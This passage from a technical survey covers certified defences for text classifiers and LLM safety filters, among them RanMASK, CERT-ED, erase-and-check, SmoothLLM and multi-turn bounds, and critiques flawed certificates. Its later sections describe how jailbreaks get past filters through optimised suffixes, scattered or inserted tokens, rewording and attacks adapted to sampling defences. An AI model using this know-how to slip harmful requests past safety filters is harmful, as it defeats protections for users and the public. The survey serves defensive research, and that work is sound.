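Ye and colleagues build each word's set from the words that can be reached through chains of synonyms, keeping the 100 closest. If a chain has fewer than 100 words, all of them get the same set, so swapping one for another does not affect the vote. Only swaps within longer chains can reduce the lead. Most long reviews could not be certified if every word's set only partly overlapped with the sets of its synonyms.

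Larger sets overlap more but hide more of the meaning. For a convolutional network on IMDB, sets of 20 words gave a clean accuracy of 88.47% and a certified accuracy of 65.58%. With 100 words the figures were 88.09% and 81.16%, and with 1,000 words they were 67.54% and 65.13%.

The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works for BERT, where it certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. In the same study, the attack of Jin and colleagues cut the accuracy of an unprotected BERT from 91% to 20.1%. Certification was much harder on a set of Amazon reviews, where the method certified 24.92% with the convolutional network, compared with 14.00% for the interval method of Jia and colleagues.

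Results from different publications are hard to compare because they use different synonym lists. The interval method certifies 74.2% of IMDB reviews with its designers' list and 79.74% with Ye and colleagues' list. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.45% on IMDB for its own method and a 7.2-point lead over the next best, although Ye and colleagues had reported a higher figure two years earlier. It also criticises SAFER for mixing words with unrelated meanings, and in its comparison SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as robustness rose.

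### Treating a sentence as a database

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) applies the privacy argument of Lecuyer and colleagues to text, treating the sentence as the database and each word as a record. Its system, WordDP, averages the classifier's scores over altered versions of the sentence, giving slightly more weight to versions whose scores are close to the original's. If the average satisfies differential privacy with constant ε, an attack can multiply or divide each label's score by at most e<sup>ε</sup>. An attack therefore cannot change the predicted label if that label's score is more than e<sup>2ε</sup> times its closest rival's. With ε = 0.5 the required ratio is 2.72, so a sentence with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 is certified, but one with scores of 0.7 and 0.3 is not.

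Wang and colleagues draw versions at random and weight the results afterwards, because calculating the weights exactly would mean running the model on every permitted version. Their method takes one run per sample plus one for the original. They report higher accuracy than earlier defences and certification more than 30 times as fast as the best earlier method.

However, they assume that all the words in a synonym set have the same set of synonyms, which is rarely true of nearest-neighbour lists. Extending the lists until it is true would produce the chains that join "good" to "bad", while cutting the chains would leave out genuine synonyms.

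### Synonyms outside the list

All these certificates require the defender to know which synonyms the attacker will use. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, call this requirement unrealistic because nothing restricts an attacker to the defender's list. They report that under the attack of Jin and colleagues, SAFER's accuracy on IMDB was 9.5%, slightly below the 10.3% of undefended BERT. This result is consistent with SAFER's theorem, which covers only listed words and only the voting system, but it suggests that little protection may remain when either condition fails.

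The synonym list defines the threat model, as the radius does for images. A defender can lengthen the list, but this leaves more versions of each text to certify and admits more swaps that change the meaning. In one example from Huang and colleagues, replacing "loudly" with "aloud" in "fails loudly in execution" changed the classifier's label from negative to positive. The label should have stayed negative, but a list that paired "good" with "bad" would force the classifier to ignore the words that decide the label. Ye and colleagues leave attacks with unlisted words to future work.

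Bouri and Saoud do without the list by limiting the network's sensitivity. They calculate the fastest rate at which each output can change with each number in the word vectors. Multiplying these rates by the size of a change gives an upper limit on its effect, whichever word caused it. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) add a second term that limits how quickly the rates themselves can change, and they describe the resulting certificates as tighter. But the first term is already a valid limit, so adding a second can only loosen it. Any benefit must come from training, where penalising both terms makes the network smoother.

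Both publications also use "certified robust accuracy" for accuracy under particular attacks, which is not a guarantee. *S-GBT* reports a headline figure of 90.7% for a convolutional network that sorts questions by topic. Bouri and colleagues measured this only on texts that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. The network's accuracy without an attack was 63.3%, so it labelled about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. The earlier method scored 67.3% on randomly chosen texts, so the reported improvement of 23.4 points may come from the change in measurement.

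### Regions with few real sentences

A certificate for a region of embedding space covers every point in it, but only a few of those points represent words. Jia and colleagues build each box to contain every listed substitute, so the extra points make certificates harder to obtain but no less valid. Huang and colleagues suspected that widely scattered synonyms were enlarging their regions. When they switched to vectors that place synonyms closer together, the share of sentences they could verify rose by up to 33.2%, while accuracy on unaltered sentences fell slightly.

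The problem is more serious for certificates defined by a distance, such as those of Liu and colleagues. They cover every vector within a small distance of the original word's vector, and that region may contain no other word. The certificate would then be correct but would not protect against any actual word replacement. Liu and colleagues reply that it does protect against any synonym inside the region. A user can check which synonyms are inside by measuring the distance to each one, so a useful evaluation would report how many real substitutes the certified regions contain, as well as the regions' size.

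Another solution is to measure distance on the text itself, by counting character edits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) introduces LipsLev, the first method for training text classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 for this edit distance. LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, so one edit can change the margin between two labels by at most 1 (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). A text classified with a margin of 2.5 therefore keeps its label after any two edits.

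A guarantee for every text within two character edits covers only real strings, and it needs no synonym list. But it suits typos better than synonyms. "Good" is three edits from "bad" and at least five from "excellent", so a radius large enough to include "excellent" would also include "bad".

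## Text classifiers certified against inserted, deleted and replaced words

A defender who doesn't know which synonyms an attacker will use can instead assume a limit on how many words change. The attacker may then replace those words with anything, including misspellings, unrelated words and opposites. The certificates below work by hiding most of the text at random, which usually hides the attacker's few changes too.

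### Masking random words

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RanMASK, which adapts Levine and Feizi's idea of hiding random pixels. RanMASK replaces a random share of the words with blanks, classifies what remains, and repeats this thousands of times to collect votes. Models such as BERT cope well with blanks because they learned language by guessing hidden words. The certificate uses the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ.

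Suppose a text has 20 words and each masked copy hides 90% of them, leaving two visible. If an attacker replaces one word, the replacement is visible in 10% of the copies. In the other 90%, the original and the altered text produce the same masked copy, so the base model gives the same label. A label that had 95% of the votes therefore keeps at least 85%. With five replaced words, at least one is visible in 44.7% of the copies, so the label keeps at least 50.3% of the votes, which is still a majority. With six, the share of affected copies rises to 52.1%, and the label could lose.

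In general, if a text has *h* words, each copy shows *k* of them, and the attacker changes *d*, the share of affected copies is

Δ = 1 − C(*h* − *d*, *k*)/C(*h*, *k*),

where C(*h*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *h*. Zeng and colleagues tighten the bound by noting that an attacker can only take away votes that the label had in the first place. Let β be the label's share of the votes among the copies of the original text that show at least one of the attacked positions. The label can then lose at most βΔ, and it is certified if its share of all votes, *p*, satisfies *p* − βΔ > 1/2.

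Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half of the texts in AG News, a set of short news items sorted by topic, against changes to any five words. For SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, they report certifying more than half against changes to any two words. Masking hurts sentiment classification more because a single word such as "love" can decide the label, and most masked copies hide that word. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 81.4% as the share of hidden words rose from 20% to 80%.

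Voting can also make a system look more robust than it is. In the preprint of the same work, Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) ran Jin and colleagues' attack against SAFER, which votes over random synonyms. On AG News, SAFER kept 78.6% accuracy when it counted votes but only 26.1% when it averaged the model's scores. The attack looks for words whose replacement lowers the score a little, and a nearly unanimous vote hides those changes, so an attacker who tried more replacements might still succeed.

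### Deleting random words

An attacker can get around a Hamming certificate by inserting one word at the start of a text, which moves every later word to a new position. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) covers such attacks by deleting random words instead of masking them. The remaining words close up, so a copy that has lost the inserted word could also have been made from the original text. The certificate measures edit distance in whole words, so a misspelt word counts as one replacement.

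The system deletes each word independently with probability *p*<sub>del</sub>. Let μ be a lower limit on the leading label's share of the votes and μ′ an upper limit on the runner-up's. The certified radius is

*r* = ⌊log<sub>*p*<sub>del</sub></sub>((2 + μ′ − μ)/2)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

The formula comes from the worst case, which the proof shows is when the attacker replaces *r* words. All *r* words are deleted from a copy with probability *p*<sub>del</sub><sup>*r*</sup>, and what remains is then the same for the original and the altered text. The classifier might label the other copies in any way. The leading label can therefore lose at most 1 − *p*<sub>del</sub><sup>*r*</sup> of the votes, and the runner-up can gain at most as much. The leading label is safe if its lead, μ − μ′, is more than twice this amount, and solving for *r* gives the formula.

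With *p*<sub>del</sub> = 0.9, μ = 0.95 and μ′ = 0.05, the fraction is 0.55. Since 0.9<sup>5</sup> is 0.59 and 0.9<sup>6</sup> is 0.53, the radius is 5 edits. Perfect agreement among the votes lowers the fraction only to 0.5, which gives a radius of 6. The deletion rate therefore limits the radius for any model to 3 edits at a rate of 80%, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%.

The guarantee is stronger against an attacker who can only insert words. Suppose a service receives a text that gets the votes above, and up to 21 of its words may be insertions. All 21 are deleted in 10.9% of the copies, and these copies look like copies of the original. Other labels get at most 5% of all the votes, so even if all of those votes came from these copies, the leading label would still have a majority among them. The original therefore has the same label. The 21-word guarantee applies only to a text as received. If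 a clean text gets the same votes and an attacker then adds words, the guarantee covers only six insertions.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on AG News, IMDB film reviews, an email spam dataset (SpamAssassin), and two sets of unreliable or satirical news (LUN and SatNews). Both methods used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, as the base model and hid 80% of the words for AG News, 95% for SatNews and 90% for the rest. Each pair of figures gives RanMASK first and CERT-ED second.

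| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy without a defence | Clean accuracy | Median radius | Texts covered (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.84% | 93.91% / 93.33% | 2 / 2 | 10<sup>12.3</sup> / 10<sup>12.7</sup> |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.47% | 86.87% / 88.26% | 2 / 2 | 10<sup>14.0</sup> / 10<sup>14.5</sup> |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.02% | 97.65% / 97.81% | 6 / 6 | 10<sup>37.5</sup> / 10<sup>38.7</sup> |
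| LUN | 270 | 99.16% | 97.91% / 98.28% | 6 / 6 | 10<sup>34.5</sup> / 10<sup>37.9</sup> |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.22% | 90.10% / 92.07% | 7 / 8 | 10<sup>47.1</sup> / 10<sup>54.8</sup> |

The last column counts every text within the radius that an attacker could write with a vocabulary of 50,265 words. This makes the methods comparable, because an edit radius of 2 covers more texts than a Hamming radius of 2. The figures for CERT-ED are lower bounds, typically about a tenth of the true number. Nearly all of these texts are nonsense, so the count is a poor measure of protection against attacks that a reader would find believable.

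CERT-ED has higher clean accuracy than RanMASK on the four datasets with long texts. It is also about three times as fast on average because the model has fewer words to process. On the short texts of AG News, masking has an advantage because the blanks show the text's original length and where words are missing. With 90% of the words hidden, RanMASK's median radius on AG News was 4, and CERT-ED's was 3.

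The median radius of 6 for spam is the most that a deletion rate of 90% allows. Raising the rate to 95% increased the median radius to 10 without reducing clean accuracy. At 99% it reached 25, with a clean accuracy of 84.19%. Spam emails evidently contain many clues, so a classifier can recognise them from only a few. A deletion rate of 99% worked less well for the IMDB film reviews, where the median radius was only 6 and clean accuracy fell to 68.02%.

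A large radius can cover edits that should change the label, as can a synonym list that is too long. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the correct label in sentiment tasks. Edit certificates are therefore better suited to detecting spam and fake news, where the evidence is spread over the whole text, than to classifying short reviews.

### Certificates for moved words

The earlier *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) certifies classifiers against synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion, and reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. It treats each attack as a change to the word vectors combined with a change in their order. To certify against deletions, for example, the system shuffles the words and blanks some of them at random. The certificate then covers deletions that stay within limits on both the number of changed vectors and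 the total distance the words move.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues calculated how many ordinary edits such a certificate covers. Suppose a text fills all 20 places in a model's input and an attacker deletes the first word. The other 19 words each move up one place, and the empty place moves 19 places to the end, for a total of 38. But even with unanimous votes, the shuffling can certify a total of at most 20. For an input of *n* words, this deletion produces a total of 2(*n* − 1) and the certificate covers at most *n*, so it cannot cover an arbitrary deletion in any input longer than two words. It cannot cover an arbitrary insertion either, because the new word can change a vector by more than the reported radii allow.

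Huang and colleagues therefore call these certificates vacuous as guarantees about edit distance. The theorems of Zhang and colleagues are still true, and they can cover a deletion near the end of a text, where few words move. But an attacker can instead delete a word near the beginning, which moves many more words.

### Filling the gaps with a language model

A large language model prompted to classify texts has not been trained for texts full of blanks, so it often mislabels them and the certified radii are small. SelfDenoise, introduced in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023), has the same model repair each masked copy before classifying it. This requires no further training and no access to the model's parameters. Filling a blank can change the meaning of a sentence, so in the version described in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models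 through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), the model can remove the blanks instead of filling them. As with denoisers for images, the repair step counts as part of the base model, so the masking theorem still applies.

Every vote now takes an extra run of a large model. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by taking replacements from lists of synonyms and similar words. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. After the replacements, the system groups the altered copies by meaning and counts only the votes of the largest group. The team reports that the method is about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model, the average radius on AG News was 3.51 words, compared with 3.08 for SelfDenoise and 2.78 for RanMASK. On school maths problems, which nobody had certified before, it was 1.16, compared with 0.92 and 0.80.

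These radii are doubtful because the method departs from the proof in three ways:

- **Synonyms.** The proof needs the copies of the original and the altered text to be identical whenever the system has replaced the attacked word. A blank achieves this, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "rude", one text gets synonyms of "thoughtful" and the other gets synonyms of "rude".
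- **Discarded votes.** Counting only the largest group increases the leading label's share. But an attack may change which group is the largest, and the bound on lost votes does not allow for this.
- **Shortening.** The radius applies to the shortened text. One changed word in the full text could alter which words the language model keeps, and so change several words in the short version.

### Broken certificates in mixture-of-experts models

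A valid certificate should hold against every attack within its radius, apart from the small share of failures that its error rate allows. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CertMoE* on three mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. The team certified 100 texts from each of two datasets, with 20% of the words hidden and a tolerated error of 10%. They then ran three standard attacks, limited to changing no more words than each certificate covered.

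On SST-2, RanMASK certified between 89% and 94% of the sentences, depending on the model, and the attacks broke between 33% and 39% of those certificates. The results for SelfDenoise were similar. In one example, the system had certified "it is one of the most honest films ever made about hollywood", and replacing "honest" with "franco" changed the label.

Wang, Gao and colleagues blame the routing. They argue that existing certificates assume a model always performs the same computation, whereas changing a word can send tokens to different experts and so change the function the model computes. Their method, CertMoE, uses votes to select a pool of likely experts in each layer and checks that the router's choices will stay within these pools. It then restricts the model to the pools and certifies the label. When CertMoE was added to RanMASK, the attacks broke 0% to 9% of the SST-2 certificates,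 but the share of sentences with a certificate fell to 38% to 64%.

This explanation conflicts with the smoothing theorem, which holds for any fixed function, however it works internally. The proof requires only that the model give identical masked copies the same label. The router's choice depends only on the text, so identical copies go to the same experts. An ordinary network also computes differently for different inputs, as its ReLUs switch on and off, and its certificates are still valid.

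The masking rate is a better explanation. With 20% of the words hidden, one changed word in a 20-word sentence is visible in 80% of the copies, so Δ is 0.8. Wang, Gao and colleagues require the leading label to be ahead by more than 2γΔ, where γ plays the same role as β. In the worst case, γ = 1, the lead would have to exceed 1.6, which is impossible because no lead can exceed 1.

A smaller constant does not help if it is correct, because the only votes an attacker certainly cannot change are those from copies in which the changed word is hidden. These are 20% of the votes, and no valid argument from vote counts alone can turn them into a guaranteed majority. The team again found many broken certificates when they repeated the test with 40% of the words hidden, which is still less than half. The results of Huang, Marchant and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They always assume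 the worst case in their formula, and their median radius was 0 on all five datasets at a deletion rate of 50%.

### How the constant is estimated

Wang, Gao and colleagues estimate the constant β from the sampled votes, following RanMASK. The true β depends on which words the attacker changes, which nobody knows in advance. In the RanMASK paper, Zeng and colleagues therefore chose positions at random, calculated β for each choice, and averaged the results. The average was almost identical to *p*, the label's share of all the votes, so they used *p* in place of β in all their experiments.

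That agreement would occur with any model. Every copy shows the same number of words, so each is equally likely to show at least one of a set of randomly chosen positions. Averaged over all such choices, β must equal *p* exactly. A real attacker instead targets the words that matter most, and for those words β can be much higher than *p*.

The estimate can therefore produce false certificates. Suppose the system hides 60% of the words in each copy of a 20-word review, and 85% of the copies are labelled "positive". The word "love" is visible in 40% of the copies, all of them labelled "positive". With β = 0.85, the label appears to lose at most 0.85 × 40% = 34% of the votes, which leaves 51%, enough to certify the label against one changed word. But if an attacker replaces "love" with "hate" and every copy that shows the word changes its label, "positive" keeps only 45%. The correct β for this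 word is 1, which gives no certificate.

Even this estimate cannot explain how RanMASK certified 94% of sentences with only 20% of the words hidden. Using *p* for β, one changed word could lose the label 80% of its votes, leaving it with at most 20% of all votes, which is not a majority. The likely reason is an error in the procedure that Zeng and colleagues printed. It raises the number of changed words one at a time until the condition fails, then returns the number that failed instead of the last one that passed. Every text with a clear majority for the right label therefore gets a radius of at least 1.

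The published results fit this reading. Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of 1 on SST-2 with 20%, 30% and 40% of the words hidden, although their condition cannot hold for even one change at those rates. On AG News, they report medians of 3, 5 and 5 with 80%, 90% and 95% hidden. Huang and colleagues reran RanMASK at the same rates and got 2, 4 and 4. If the code behind the CertMoE tests contains the same error, the broken certificates mostly show how often one changed word can flip the label of a short sentence.

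CertMoE's own certificates have the same weakness. The restricted model needs the same lead at the same masking rate, so the theorem cannot justify a certificate for even one changed word. The experiments with larger pools support this. On one model, attacks broke 6% of the certificates when each pool held 20% of the experts, 45% when it held 40%, and 48% when it held 60%. They broke 33% when there was no routing check. A sound method would stay within its error rate whatever the size of the pools, because a larger pool only makes it easier for the router's choices to stay inside it.

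The figures at the chosen pool size are probably low because the routing check selects sentences whose labels are hard to flip. The check may be a useful filter, but it is not a guarantee. Wang, Gao and colleagues did not run the same test on a model without experts. Such a model's certificates would withstand the attacks if the routing is at fault, but many would also break if the fault is in the calculation.

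RanMASK is sound if it sets β to 1, returns the last number of changes that passes, and hides more than half of the words. SelfDenoise can use the same correction because its repair step doesn't affect the theorem. In the AG News setting with 90% of the words hidden, each copy of a 38-word text shows four words, and certifying five changes then requires about 94.6% of the votes, compared with 90.2% under the estimate. With the correction, some texts with less decisive votes lose their certificates, and hiding that many words also reduces accuracy on short sentences about sentiment.

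## Safety filters certified against text added to a harmful prompt

A safety filter is a text classifier that labels each prompt as harmful or harmless before a language model answers it. The certificates for inserted and replaced words protect both labels, but a filter usually needs protection only for the harmful label, because an attacker wants a harmful request to pass as harmless and rarely has a reason to attempt the reverse. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, use this asymmetry to build a simpler certificate that covers longer additions.

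These filters are certified against an attacker who keeps the harmful request intact and adds up to *d* tokens of any kind. The added tokens are often a meaningless string found by a search program. One unprotected filter flagged every harmful test prompt, but flagged none after a search program added 20 tokens to each.

### Erasing tokens and checking the rest

The method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt as received and on shortened versions of it. If the attacker can add text only at the end, it erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to the last *d* tokens. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any version.

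Suppose the request is "Explain how to pick a lock", the attacker adds three words, and each word is one token. With *d* = 5, the filter checks the full text and five shortened versions. The version with three words erased is the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the system must also flag the attacked prompt, whatever the three words were. PatchCleanser uses the same argument for images, where one of the masks must cover the whole sticker.

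The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. It is the same for every *d*, and measuring it requires no attacks. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests. The language model Llama 2, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", flagged 92% of them. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that the team trained on 400 of the requests, flagged all of the other 120. With no misses in 120 trials, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 2.5%, and this limit applies only to requests like those in AdvBench.

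A majority vote over the same shortened versions would certify much less than erase-and-check, which needs the filter to be right about only one of them. If the attacker adds more than *d*/2 tokens, more than half of the versions still contain some of those tokens, and the filter could misclassify all of these versions.

The theorem assumes that the attacker adds whole tokens, but users type characters, which the system then splits into tokens. If someone adds "smith" directly after a prompt ending in "lock" and the system treats "locksmith" as one token, erasing tokens cannot recover the original prompt. Erasing characters instead would avoid this problem but require more checks.

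### The number of checks

An attacker may also insert a block of text in the middle of the request or scatter single tokens through it. The system then has to try erasing every possible block or set of tokens. For a received prompt of *n* tokens, text at the end takes *d* + 1 checks, and a single block takes *nd* − *d*(*d* − 1)/2 + 1. Scattered tokens take C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*), where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tokens from *n*. The table gives the totals for a prompt of 30 tokens.

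| Where the attacker adds tokens | Checks for up to 3 tokens | Checks for up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 88 | 411 |
| Scattered | 4,526 | about 1.05 billion |

With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, covering a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.30 seconds per prompt. Covering two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds, four took 4.59 seconds and six took 28.11 seconds. The prompts were very short, averaging about 14 tokens and never exceeding 30. For a prompt of 300 tokens, covering three scattered tokens would require about 4.5 million checks.

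Kumar and colleagues also tried faster methods without the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened versions of a prompt. It caught more than 90% of the prompts with optimised endings, because the filter often flags several shortened versions of an attacked prompt. An attacker who knew about the sampling could look for additions that leave only one version that the filter flags, which the system would miss 70% of the time.

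### Why false alarms increase

Each extra check is another chance for the filter to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, it would flag 2% of harmless prompts with 21 checks, 34% with 411, and 99% with 4,526. The shortened versions of a prompt resemble one another, so errors tend to occur together and fewer harmless prompts are flagged than these figures suggest.

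For additions of up to 20 tokens at the end, the system passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. For inserted blocks, DistilBERT still passed 98.3%, but Llama 2 did so much worse that the team tested it only up to 12 tokens. DistilBERT probably did better because its training included shortened harmless prompts, labelled as harmless.

However, the harmless prompts, which ChatGPT wrote, were easy. A typical one is "Describe the life and contributions of Marie Curie." A request such as "Explain how to rob a bank in this board game" is harder, because erasing the last four words leaves a text the filter should flag. A better filter or algorithm can't remove this kind of false alarm, because a guarantee that covers every addition of up to *d* tokens also covers additions that make the request harmless.

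### SmoothLLM and its assumption

Many developers rely on the language model itself to refuse harmful requests. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tries to protect these refusals by making several copies of the prompt, changing a share of the characters in each at random, and having the model answer every copy. A separate program judges whether each answer is harmful, and the system returns one of the answers that match the majority verdict.

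SmoothLLM is based on the observation that optimised endings are fragile. Without a defence, these endings succeeded on 98% of requests to the model Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it replaced random characters in more than six copies of the prompt. The random changes also make the model less useful. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

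The certificate assumes that an attack fails exactly when at least *k* characters of the added text have changed, a property called *k*-instability. The chance that the attack fails on one copy is then the chance that at least *k* of that copy's random changes fall in the added text. From this, the binomial formula gives the chance that the vote is correct.

For example, a prompt might have 168 characters, 95 of them added by the attacker, which is the average for the attacks on Llama 2. Changing 10% of the characters means 16 replacements, about nine of them in the added text. If *k* = 8, a single copy defeats the attack about 78% of the time, and a vote among ten copies does so about 99% of the time. If *k* = 12, a single copy succeeds 9% of the time and the vote about 0.1% of the time. Voting therefore strengthens the defence when a single copy usually defeats the attack, but weakens it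 when a single copy usually fails.

The defender cannot choose *k*, because it is a property of the attack. Taken literally, the assumption rules out any other successful ending of the same length that differs in *k* or more characters, although attackers often find several. Robey and colleagues call it a simplifying assumption and support it with tests on endings from one search program. Attacks written in ordinary language survive character changes better, since a sentence with a few typos is still understandable. Against one such attack, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

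Without the assumption, the usual smoothing argument gives no guarantee when SmoothLLM overwrites only about 10% of the characters, for the same reason that RanMASK has to hide more than half of the words. Overwriting most of the characters would make the prompt unreadable.

Robey and colleagues found that attacks adapted to SmoothLLM were no stronger than ordinary ones. But Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, ran a more thorough search and got past SmoothLLM on 32% to 38% of 50 requests, depending on the model. They suspect the true figure is higher. Twenty added tokens are enough to change what a request appears to mean, and random changes make it hard for a search program to tell which additions help.

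### Repairing the altered copies

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step. After changing random characters or words in copies of the prompt, the system corrects, paraphrases or summarises each copy so that the model receives normal text. The system refuses if most of the answers are refusals, and otherwise answers the original prompt.

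The table shows their results for Vicuna. Each attack column gives the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last column gives accuracy on a test of following harmless instructions.

| Defence | Optimised endings | Prompts rewritten by a language model | Combined jailbreak strategies | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
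| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-Rectify preserves the model's usefulness best, but with ten copies it takes 7.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single copy. Erase-and-check roughly halves accuracy on harmless instructions. It passes accepted prompts to the model unaltered, so the loss presumably comes from rejecting harmless prompts by mistake. If so, these false alarms are far more common here than in its designers' tests.

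The word "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about voting. If each copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2*N*)),

then a vote among *N* copies leads to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε. For ten copies and ε = 0.05, each copy must be refused about 89% of the time. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but an exact binomial calculation shows that about 70% is enough.

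The theorem is correct, but it starts from the refusal rate for a single copy, which an attacker tries to reduce. Lin and colleagues assume that this rate rises by at least *L* for each unit of disruption, and they call *L* a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a quantity can change, so it cannot ensure that refusals rise at all. The proof does not rule out a prompt whose meaning survives both the disruption and the repair. The low attack rates in the table are therefore test results, as they would be for an uncertified defence.

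### What the votes alone can prove

Chen and colleagues make no assumption about the attack. They certify a smoothed filter, which flags a prompt if an underlying filter flags a large enough share of the prompt's randomly altered copies. If the system masks each token with probability β, replacing *d* tokens lowers the flagged share, *p*<sub>A</sub>, by at most 1 − β<sup>*d*</sup>, as with random deletion in CERT-ED. If β = 0.9 and the underlying filter flags every altered copy of the original request, it still flags at least 53% of the copies after an attacker replaces six tokens.

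A safety filter can use a threshold below one half. If it flags a prompt whenever at least 10% of the copies look harmful, the same calculation covers 21 replaced tokens, but false alarms become more likely. Erase-and-check is the extreme case of this trade-off, because it flags a prompt if even one version is flagged.

For other kinds of random change, Chen and colleagues find the bound by constructing the worst possible filter, as in the proof for Gaussian noise. The calculation is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with items of the lowest total value. For the same *p*<sub>A</sub>, replacing tokens with random ones gives a certificate at least as strong as masking them does, though the difference disappears as the vocabulary grows.

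The certified radii are small. With GPT-4o as the filter and random replacement, the average radius on AdvBench was 2.02 replaced tokens, which can include tokens in the request itself. With Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 when the attacker could change only tokens in a padded region set aside for the added text. Erase-and-check covers 20 tokens added at the end with 21 checks, but it offers no protection if the attacker changes even one word of the request.

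The same mathematics could certify a model's answers if there were a judge that always recognised a safe answer. Chen and colleagues expect useful certificates of this kind to remain difficult to obtain without more information about the network, so their experiments certify only filters.

### Conversations with several turns

An attacker can also spread an attack over several messages. If a model stays safe with probability at least *p* after any permitted message, it stays safe for *k* turns with probability at least *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. When *p* is 95%, this lower bound falls to about 60% over ten turns.

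Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to improve on it. They assume that each message is within five character edits of a reference prompt. They also assume "safety persistence", which means that after any permitted message, with probability at least β, the conversation stays safe and keeps a fixed fraction of its distance from unsafe states. They combine the resulting bound of β<sup>*k*</sup> with separate estimates for clusters of similar conversations.

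The reported bounds for GPT-4o are 0.55 for five turns and 0.32 for ten. For Llama 2, the bound falls from 0.36 at five turns to 0.02 at twenty. Even if these figures are right, up to 45% of five-turn conversations with GPT-4o could become unsafe.

Persistence cannot provide the improvement that Liu and colleagues describe. It requires the conversation to stay safe and also meet a distance condition, so it cannot be more probable than staying safe alone. The true β therefore never exceeds the true *p*, and β<sup>*k*</sup> never exceeds *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. For Llama 2, the team reports a β of 0.79 and a *p* of 0.78, which is possible only because both numbers are estimates.

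The estimate of β has a more serious problem. β is defined by the worst permitted message, but the team estimates it by sampling about 100 combinations of conversation and edited message per cluster and counting how often the model stays safe. If 1% of the possible edits to a message made the model comply every time, random sampling would put β near 0.99. An attacker who found one of those edits would succeed every time, so the true β would be zero. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for an attacker who chooses the message. The published figures therefore describe how safe the model is under random typing errors and are not worst-case certificates.

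Liu and colleagues also tested scripted conversations that move gradually from innocent questions to a harmful request. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of the five-turn conversations, above the bound of 55%. But they acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not cover attacks that work through meaning, and a stronger attack might succeed more often than the script.

### Requests outside the certificates

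Erase-and-check guarantees nothing for a harmful request that the filter misses in its original form. Llama 2, used as the filter, missed 8% of AdvBench, or about 42 requests, and an attacker would not have to add anything to them. A larger *d* does not raise the certified rate, because that rate depends only on the filter.

A request reworded from scratch also falls outside the guarantee, because erasing tokens from the new version does not restore the old one, and a paraphrase usually changes far more than two tokens. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 published attacks, 23 of which work only on the prompt as a whole, for example through role-play, translation or persuasion. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the attack that combines such strategies got past erase-and-check 14% to 40% of the time, depending on the model.

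If the filter flags a reworded request on its own, the certificate protects that wording against additions too. But the certified rate is an average over a fixed list of requests, and an attacker can search for a wording outside the list that the filter misses. Covering every wording requires a guarantee about the model's replies that holds for all prompts, such as Emde and colleagues' limit on the probability of off-topic answers.

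## A chatbot certified to stay on its subject for every prompt

VALID, a method from Emde and colleagues, certifies a chatbot's replies for any prompt. It is for chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering health questions.

### Certificates for replies

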